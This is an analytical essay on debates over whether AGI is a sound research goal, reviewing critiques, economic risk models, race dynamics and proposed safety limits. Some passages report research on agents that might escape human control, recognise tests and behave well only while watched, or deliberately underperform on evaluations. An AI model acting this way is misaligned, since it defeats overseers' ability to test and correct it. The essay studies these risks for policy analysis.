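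A legal guide from Louisiana State University suggests another way to handle open-ended machines. A lawnmower is dangerous in a limited number of ways, so good engineering can make it fairly safe for a beginner. Engineering can't do that for an aeroplane, so we train the pilot. The same reasoning would support restricting who uses a general system and for what. But companies give their assistants to everyone, and training users would be harder than training pilots because a general system has no specific purpose to train them for.

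Gebru and Torres are right that no single certificate can establish that a general system is safe, and that a list of dangers includes only those someone has thought of. But it doesn't follow that nobody should build one, since governments depend on nuclear early-warning systems that no one has tested in a nuclear war. The argument is strongest against releasing a general system to the public for any use, and much weaker against studying one in a laboratory.

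Some researchers who worry about human extinction think that even keeping advanced AI in the laboratory is not safe enough. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* article, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell consider agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and that plan far ahead to get it. Such an agent might work out that people can withhold its reward, and that it would collect more if they couldn't. Testers could give it a real opportunity to escape their control to see whether it would act on this, but if the agent is capable enough, the test is itself dangerous. Without a real opportunity, the agent may recognise that it is in a test and behave well, and the testers would learn very little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents beyond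 a certain level of capability.

The two worries sound alike but have different remedies. Gebru and Torres worry that a system lacks a specification, which can be fixed by stating what the system is for. That would not resolve the worry of Cohen and colleagues, because an agent whose only job is to maximise a factory's output has a clear purpose and could still resist anyone who tried to stop it. Gebru and Torres are also concerned mainly with present chatbots, most of which fall outside the concern of Cohen and colleagues. The two groups share few other premises, and Gebru regards talk of extinction as part of the hype, so their agreement that testing falls short is some evidence that the difficulty is real.

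Keep the Future Human, a proposal motivated by catastrophic risk, would class creating and operating AI that is at once highly general, capable and autonomous as "abnormally dangerous", and make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a victim need not show that anyone was careless. The proposal therefore does not need to specify which tests would be enough, and a court would not have to decide whether the developer had tested the system properly. Refusing to build such a system is also less unusual than it sounds. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast on which Torres appeared, one speaker pointed out that companies decide every day not to build some technology, often because it would not be profitable.

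### What the goal does to research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are less concerned with whether an AGI would be safe than with how pursuing one affects the field. The sixteen authors, who include Gebru's former colleague Margaret Mitchell, describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and they think that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

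Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the most familiar trap the *illusion of consensus*. People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing, so journalists and advertisers repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object only to disagreement that nobody notices. Open disagreement can be useful, as it has been among researchers who study fairness, who have learned that the word covers incompatible formulas and values. Bender (2026) finds a similar confusion in the broader term "artificial intelligence", which may mean doing something that only people could do before, or doing anything that people can do.

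Vague goals also lead to what the authors call *supercharging bad science*. They cite researchers who took their model's ability to connect particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of imagination. Without an account of what imagination would be in a machine, no experiment could show that they were wrong. A related fault is to try things until something works and then write up the result as if it had confirmed a prediction. A researcher who aims to halve the error rate on Hausa speech can fail, but nearly any result will pass for a step towards AGI.

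*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about what matters as a technical question. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it earns across every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to simple environments. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight, so one that takes ten more bits counts 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter's decision to weight environments this way is a choice about what matters, even though the formula looks like pure mathematics. It gives a ward full of sick children far less weight than a game of noughts and crosses, because the ward takes many more bits to describe.

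Other definitions involve similar choices. Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten areas of cognition equal weight, so long-term memory counts as much as mathematics. They did not derive this weighting from an experiment. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for such choices to be made openly and with more public participation. A defender of AGI can accept all this and reply that defining health also involves judgements about which lives go well, yet doctors can still recognise a broken leg.

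In a *goal lottery*, luck or money decides which goals a field adopts. Neural networks came back into favour in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once happened to suit them. For decades before that, researchers had neglected them for reasons that turned out to be bad, while industry bet on "expert systems", which follow handwritten rules. The paper counts OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value as a goal lottery, along with the race for top scores on popular tests, where a high score brings a researcher prestige whether or not it means anything outside the test. The history of neural networks supports the paper's warning against staking everything on one approach, and it is also a case in which a stubborn minority with an unfashionable aim was right.

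*Generality debt* takes its name from "technical debt", programmers' term for the later problems caused by putting off work. A developer who says that a tool is general can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight senses of "general" in machine learning, among them the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and whether people find the results surprising. It takes an example from Gebru and Torres, a system advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which can't be tested under standard operating conditions because it has none.

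In the last trap, *normalized exclusion*, experts from other disciplines and the people a technology affects have no say in its aims. For example, image-recognition software of the kind that Google, Apple and Meta use mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after the first reports. The paper also cites the profit test for AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, reportedly at least $100 billion. Few of the "countless communities" AGI is meant to serve would have chosen that threshold.

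Most of these examples show that a trap exists, but not the harder claim that AGI makes it worse. The image-recognition software did one job, and nobody sold it as a step towards general intelligence. Researchers chased test scores in image classification and translation long before most of them mentioned AGI. To show that AGI makes the traps worse, one would want to compare subfields that treat AGI as their goal with subfields that don't, and the authors offer no such comparison. Their case is strongest on generality debt, because the problem comes from what the goal means, and on the illusion of consensus, because the definitions do conflict.

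They recommend stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals at once, and letting more people help choose them. Pursuing many goals would mean spreading money and computing power over many approaches and putting much less of both into AGI. The people helping to choose would include users, workers who label data, and researchers in disciplines such as psychology that have studied intelligence for generations. The authors accept that a single shared goal may be necessary in some fields, such as climate change.

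They also answer the view that AGI would be a good goal if it were better defined. They consider the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues a serious attempt that makes some of the traps less serious, and they admit that they can't rule out a better definition. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal mostly because it would unify the field, and any unifying goal, however defined, leaves less room for others. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" now raise such high expectations that careful definitions won't stop interested parties from reading utopia or doom into them. If the field must have one overall aim, they would make it "supporting and benefiting human beings".

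Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' point about terminology is persuasive, since a definition in a research paper has little influence on headlines. Their substitute goal of benefiting human beings is less persuasive, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, and companies that pursue AGI already promise that it will benefit all of humanity. They would leave the disagreement to democratic deliberation, which might produce a legitimate answer but probably not a specific one.

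A field can work towards a vague aim, as medicine does. Doctors have no agreed definition of health, but their trials test how a given dose of a drug affects a specific outcome in patients with a specific disease. AI researchers could likewise keep AGI as a general aim and report progress on particular tasks. On this view, the traps are a good reason not to measure progress by AGI or give it most of the field's resources, but a much weaker reason not to hope for it.

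### A proof that the goal is out of reach

A goal may also be poor because nobody can reach it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that building human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time or data needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic amount is enough, even though a solution exists.

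They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution, *D*, of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of ones and zeros. Ingenia's task is to find a program that fits in the available memory and behaves somewhat as people do.

Ingenia's task is designed to be as easy as possible. The data contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and a program that would do the job is guaranteed to exist. The program need only do slightly better than chance. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and people might show any of four of them in a given situation. A random guess is then human-like 25% of the time. The program must beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer, and for a situation of *n* bits a margin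 of 1/*n*² is enough. At 100 bits that is one extra success in 10,000 tries. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof connects this task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable.

1. The puzzle supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The solver must say which.
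2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's samples several times and try each resulting program on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin, the solver answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise the solver answers that none does.
4. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. Since no one can do that, Ingenia has no fast learning method.

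"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", meaning that it will seem human-like only until someone tests it properly.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the gap is in the second step. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the solver applies it to whatever samples the puzzle supplies. These might come from a cryptographic function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the means to reverse it. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave but useless on such samples, in which case it would not solve the puzzle.

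Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. The mathematics doesn't depend on *D* being about people. If human behaviour were replaced with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify them, although machines have done so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

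If van Rooij and colleagues mean a method that must work on any distribution, as they write in their appendix, then the theorem is sound. But it then shows only that some things can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The theorem does require that a computer be able to generate samples from the distribution quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since it allows samples in which the chess moves break the rules.

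One might defend the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including ciphers, so human behaviour does contain hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written working, the learning problem may become easy. If the data leave out a secret key, no one could expect a machine to guess it, and we could learn nothing about intelligence from its failure. A repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that an interesting part of it is hard to learn. It would also have to account for the fact that some learning methods suit some kinds of data, as certain neural networks suit photographs.

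This rebuttal succeeds against the proof, and Guerzhoy is careful not to claim more. It doesn't show that anyone can build AGI.

The progress since 2024 doesn't refute the theorem either, because the theorem concerns how the required computing resources grow as situations become more complex without limit, and no list of successes can contradict that. The theorem also concerns imitating human behaviour, which an AI system isn't doing when it proves a new mathematical result. Developers now train such systems partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives the systems information that Ingenia's samples don't contain. A machine could therefore meet Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is based only on results, without solving Ingenia's problem.

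The forecast that van Rooij and colleagues drew from the theorem has held up less well. They wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to situations of real complexity, and they included reasoning and problem-solving among the abilities that machines would fail to capture. That is hard to reconcile with AI systems proving new theorems in analysis. The authors could reply that these systems still differ from people in kind, and the systems' persistent trouble with long-term memory supports that reply. But they also hold that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes their forecast very hard to prove wrong, because every success can be attributed to poor testing.

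### Where the goal came from

Gebru and Torres explain why so many people want to build AGI by tracing the goal to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children, through seven later movements whose initials make up the word TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience. When their draft mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they kept having to list the movements he had belonged to or influenced.

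| Movement | Central idea, as Torres explains it | Its place in the alleged chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | use technology to enhance human beings radically | connects the rest to eugenics |
| Extropianism | the first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s | Bostrom took part in it |
| Singularitarianism | a machine that improves itself will soon tower over us | makes AI the decisive technology |
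| Cosmism | spread into space and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel wrote its modern manifesto |
| Rationalism | learn to reason as well as possible | shares people and conferences with effective altruism |
| Effective altruism | do as much good as possible | its donors gave Anthropic much of its early money, Gebru says |
| Longtermism | an action's value depends mostly on its effects in the far future | makes AGI matter more than present problems |

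The connection to eugenics is mainly through transhumanism. Globaia, in *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to Torres, the early eugenicists wanted to breed better people over many generations, and some of them later asked why they should stop at humans. A second wave took up that idea when genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to make this possible in a single generation. Gebru found the link between transhumanism and AGI in the 2007 book on AGI that Goertzel edited and in his other writings, where he hoped for a "transhuman AGI" and for successors to humanity.

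Longtermism is the motive for putting AGI first. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could someday live in the reachable universe. If some work on AGI raised the chance of that future by only one in 10^40, it would add 10^18 lives in expectation, nearly 800 million times the 1.3 billion people who now live in severe poverty. Anyone who accepts this calculation has a reason to set poverty aside. Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement and left partly because they found its arguments about future populations weaker than they had supposed. Many philosophers distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit.

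Gebru and Torres also allege a continuity of attitudes, pointing to the movements' preoccupation with IQ and to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed (2026) took up their view that the hope of paradise and the fear of extinction belong together. Ahmed argued that the fear drives believers to build AGI first, and that the humanity they mean to save leaves out Black people.

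*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines 14 texts by leading figures in AI. Ten of them describe a nearly utopian future and present technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. This is good evidence of a shared faith in technology, but not of eugenics, since socialists and railway promoters have talked in the same way.

Critics of the TESCREAL acronym doubt that the grouping explains anything. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes it as a loosely connected set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and questions whether we learn anything about people by applying the label to them. Torres concedes that the bundle contains both accelerationists, who want AGI quickly, and "doomers", who expect it to kill us. Because the label covers both groups, it doesn't help predict whether a given member will try to build AGI or stop it. Even *Unsocial Intelligence*, which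 is itself critical of AGI, warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

The chronology is also a problem for this argument. A 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues traces the goal of human-level AI to the 1955 proposal for the summer workshop that gave the field its name, three decades before organised transhumanism. Gebru does think eugenic undertones go back to the field's founders, but undertones are a much looser connection than the "direct link" she describes in Goertzel's case. Goertzel also runs none of the laboratories that now lead the field.

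A more general objection is that an idea's origin does not settle its worth. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statisticians correlation and regression, which epidemiologists and researchers who measure racial bias in software use every day. On this view, Huxley's motives don't discredit AGI any more than Galton's discredit regression.

Gebru and Torres have an answer to this, though their case would be stronger if they put it at the centre. According to Jaiswal, they hold that the movements drive the race to AGI even though many people in it don't share these views and may not know how close their own views are. The history then explains why engineers accept a goal that breaks an ordinary rule of engineering. If researchers pursue AGI because a few rich believers fund it, the number of researchers pursuing it is poor evidence that it is worth pursuing. This argument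 removes one reason for confidence in the goal without discrediting the goal because of its origins, and it leaves the other reasons to be judged on their merits.

The argument requires the believers to be the main reason people pursue AGI, but there are other possible reasons. A machine that could do most paid work would be worth a fortune even to an investor who shared none of their beliefs. Scientists have wanted to understand intelligence for its own sake, and companies want to reach AGI before their rivals do. Jaiswal reports that, by the authors' count, current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements and their causes. This shows that believers provided a good deal of the funding, especially when AGI was a fringe interest. It can't show that the goal would be abandoned if they lost interest now.

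The part of the history most relevant to current research is the measurement of minds. Early eugenicists ranked people by a single quantity, and Gebru and Torres suspect that AGI researchers have inherited the habit. Some have, to a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues report a single percentage, which a reader can easily mistake for an IQ. Burnell and colleagues prefer separate scores, which avoid this problem.

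## The case for pursuing AGI under safeguards

People who want AGI research to continue usually start with the benefits. A machine that could do most intellectual work might cure diseases and make everyone far richer, so giving it up would be a loss, even if nobody noticed. Supporters add that somebody will build AGI anyway, so careful developers should be among the first, and that tests and limits can keep the risk acceptable. These claims depend on one another, because large benefits don't justify a risk that nobody can control, and having careful developers among the first does little good if their safeguards fail.

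AI companies point to benefits that have already arrived. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, mentions faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments and better defence against cyberattacks. The company had sounded more modest a year earlier, when its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that "not much about the world changed" after computers learned to hold a conversation. The theorems and software repairs of 2026 are firmer evidence than either statement, because other people can check them. But they came from systems that most definitions don't count as AGI, so they are a better argument for AI research in general than for making AGI its goal.

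Most of the promised benefit is still in the future. Whether it justifies the risk depends on how large both are, and a few researchers have tried to compare the two quantitatively.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of running it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher standard of living for good. Jones calculates how many years society should run the AI.

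1. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10%.
2. It also risks everyone's life, so the model needs a price for life. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption.
3. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, one more year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. If the chance is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should never start.
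4. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra money. At a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption. This value reaches ten after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%, so this society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

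Many economists think that extra money loses its value faster than this as people get richer. Under the common assumption of a "risk aversion" of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches ten once people are 57% richer. Society stops at that point, after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of only 4%. Jones calculated the 1% and 2% rows in the table below, and the other two rows follow from the same formulas.

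| Chance of extinction per year | Logarithmic utility: years of AI | Total risk | Steeper assumption: years of AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommended time to run AI from 40 years to none. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real risk to within a percentage point, so a government can't base a policy on this table. In the first row, with logarithmic utility, safeguards that halve the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would increase the total risk that society accepts, because society would run the safer AI for a century longer.

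In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start and lets AI improve medicine. On the steeper assumption, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because money can improve a person's life only so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life is a better argument for taking the risk than greater wealth, although companies and governments talk at least as much about growth.

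Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls to about 3% without medical gains and rises above 90% with them, since future people would enjoy the longer lives too. This strange result depends partly on treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because humanity would recover from the second. Jones acknowledges this and expects that the acceptable risk would be lower in a model that distinguished the two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more cautious answer with a different model, in which a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

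### Counting years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He initially counts only years of life, leaving out money. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, but would live about 1,400 more if superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If risk is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

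That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years of life instead of the 40 they expect now, the acceptable risk would be 33%. Twenty extra years for everyone would still be among the greatest achievements in medicine.

Society could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year and works out the best delay. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

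| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But some people who would have survived the launch and lived for centuries die during that year. Bostrom's basic model turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Four-fifths of those who die would have survived the launch, so a year's wait deprives 2% of people of the longer life. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

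The real death rate is much lower. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. Most people die old, so the death rate among people alive now will start low and rise. With a death rate of 1%, the loss from waiting a year falls to 0.8%, and the same formula gives a delay of more than eight years. Most of the urgency in this case therefore comes from a simplification in the model.

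Bostrom also openly leaves out everyone not yet born. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this omission makes the paper reckless, especially from a philosopher who became known for arguing that future generations matter enormously. Häggström adds that people care about more than their own lifespans, and that the paper doesn't mention consent. A patient agrees to surgery, but a few developers would be making this decision for eight billion people. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

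Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections. One pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. The model can't represent such outcomes, because its worst result is zero further years of life. Bostrom answered that the paper explores one moral view among several, and that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His description of governments is fair, but it is weak support for risking extinction, since a voter who ignores the year 3000 when thinking about pensions may still mind very much if humanity no longer exists by then.

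Both models show that even people who take the risk of extinction seriously can have reasons to build AGI. They also show that the decision depends heavily on whether, and how quickly, safety research can reduce that risk.

### If others will build it anyway

A company that thinks the risk worth taking still has to explain why it should be the one to take it. The usual answer assumes that AGI will arrive whatever any one company does, so a company can only affect who builds it first and how carefully. On this view, if a careful developer drops out, a less careful one will take its place. A careful developer with a lead can use some of its lead time for safety work and show governments which precautions are practical.

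Companies and governments both use versions of this argument. Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Häggström describes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a long list of ways AI could go terribly wrong, combined with an insistence that pushing ahead is the only option. Amodei has also called for the leading companies to slow down together. The two positions are consistent, because a company can refuse to slow down alone and still support a joint slowdown.

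But every competitor can reason in the same way. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, observes that each company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power. At most one of them can be right. Each new entrant also brings in more money and gives the others another rival to fear, so AGI becomes more likely as more people believe it is inevitable.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Gan, an economist, bases the model on an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. On those assumptions, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Stopping is therefore less dangerous than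 a six-month lead suggests, because the follower loses its main source of ideas.

The 81% figure also weakens the case for being in the lead. If it is roughly right, a leader that keeps going to stay ahead of a careless rival is supplying most of that rival's progress. But the figure is derived from assumptions, and nobody has measured it. It also describes a follower that copies well and researches slowly, so it might not fit two equally strong laboratories.

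Gan's model still partly supports the fear of stopping alone. A leader that slows below the speed of the follower's own research loses its lead unless it finishes first. A country can even make the world less safe if its rules slow its own companies late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. The model instead supports a joint agreement, which leaves both countries better off than if both race. But racing is also a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

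The argument for taking part is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose rules that bind every competitor. A company's attitude to such rules is therefore a fair test of whether it believes the argument. OpenAI has moved some way towards supporting them. In October 2025 it set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, it now describes people and machines working together, and Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want an international body that could slow development if necessary. Asking for such a body commits a company to very little until a government offers to create one.

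### Tests before release and reasons to stop

A developer's safety framework connects test results to decisions about building or releasing a model. The developer first writes down which abilities would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

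The company then tests for that ability. To find out whether a model helps with biological weapons, the company can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 4 out of 50 succeed without the model and 15 out of 50 succeed with it, the model has nearly quadrupled the success rate. If that increase crosses the threshold, the company has to add protections or hold the model back. The protections might include training the model to refuse requests for help with such weapons, screening what users ask, and guarding the model against theft.

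A framework has the limited aim of committing the company to a decision before it has spent heavily on the model and has customers waiting. It doesn't answer Gebru and Torres's objection about untestable systems.

Bostrom includes testing in a more detailed version of the timing model, in which nobody knows the system's true risk in advance and its chance of failing each test equals that risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass three such tests less than 1% of the time. One with a 20% chance would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10% chance about three-quarters of the time. The tests therefore catch extremely dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, testing improves the outcome, because developers can launch sooner when the tests go well and wait when they go badly. Bostrom adds that this works only if the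 people in charge are willing to let the results change their plans.

The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. That assumption doesn't hold if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, since such a system might carry an 80% risk and still pass every time. Häggström writes that a growing body of evidence, some of it from Anthropic, suggests that present systems are starting to develop this kind of awareness. Thresholds face a similar problem if a model deliberately underperforms, because testers would record a hidden ability as missing. Testing is still useful, because researchers can look for signs of deception inside the model and a failed test remains informative, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a simpler machine.

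Another approach is to limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors estimate the chance that a company's AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and that the government cap it at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would run an 11% risk of causing one.

In a second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a country could keep to such a limit without losing its lead. The paper's scenario begins when AI can write all the software that AI research needs and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything.

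1. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A rival would need another 12 to catch up, so development can last at most 30 months.
2. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times.
3. On the paper's assumptions, a laboratory that put all its computers to work on safety would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or a little over 17 months altogether.
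4. If safety research were only 57% as productive as that, the halvings alone would take all 30 months. Below that level, no plan can keep both the safety limit and the lead.

Gan finds a plan that is close to the best possible. The laboratory spends its first months only on safety, then follows the full-speed programme. By then its computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share and the rest can go to safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI over five years.

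The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and many researchers would put it far lower. Whatever the figure, safety research has to reduce the danger as fast as more capable systems increase it, and nobody has measured how fast it can. Gan reports Amodei's argument that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give researchers another year or two. Even if Amodei is right, a regulator can't quantify the benefit. An 8% chance of catastrophe counts as a success in this scenario, but under the steeper assumption in Jones's second model, that risk is too high to accept for any amount of money.

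### The limits that companies proposed in autumn 2026

The safety standards that company heads signed with President Trump at the White House are voluntary, so each company decides how seriously to take them. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and could raise the limits as safety techniques improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They warned that even if an AI had exactly the goals its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

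This is a large concession from a company whose charter commits it to building AGI, but it leaves that commitment in place. The limits restrict how far a machine may exceed human ability, so a machine that only matched people would be allowed. The proposal therefore does not address the objection of critics who oppose AGI itself.

The laboratories would also need a way to measure how capable a system is. Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that one number can therefore track progress across companies. OpenAI published its own figures, even though competitors can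 use them to see where it stands.

In return, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He too wants shared measures, in particular to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers measure it after a model has learned from text but before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Perplexity therefore doesn't reflect anything the model learns in that stage.

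A company that had reached a limit on perplexity could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, so the limit might change how companies build AI without slowing them down. Perplexity may still be useful as one of several measures, and Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He quotes a comment from METR, which evaluates AI models, that perplexity is much better than counting computing power alone, since developers keep learning to get more from the same computers. Pachocki and Kaplan both accept that companies should sometimes hold back, which makes their disagreement more productive than most arguments about AGI, but neither proposal names anyone who could make a company stop.

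### Powerful tools without AGI

Aguirre thinks that people can have most of the benefits without building AGI, which he describes as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has superhuman ability but does only one job. A chatbot that waits for instructions can be general without being autonomous. Aguirre would allow powerful "Tool AI" systems, which have one or two of these properties, but block systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

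Aguirre would do this partly through the strict liability mentioned earlier, with exemptions for safer designs, and partly through rules that tighten as systems become more dangerous. He would also put hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies and require security features in the chips. The ban need not be permanent, as he would let humanity decide to build more independent systems once it knows how to do so safely.

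If tools can deliver most of the benefits, the calculations in favour of AGI justify much less risk. In Bostrom's cautious example, superintelligence raises the remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60 and justifies a 33% risk. Suppose tools alone could raise it to 55. Superintelligence would then add only five years, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 8%. Bostrom agreed in the LessWrong discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he saw as a reason to make any pause as late as possible.

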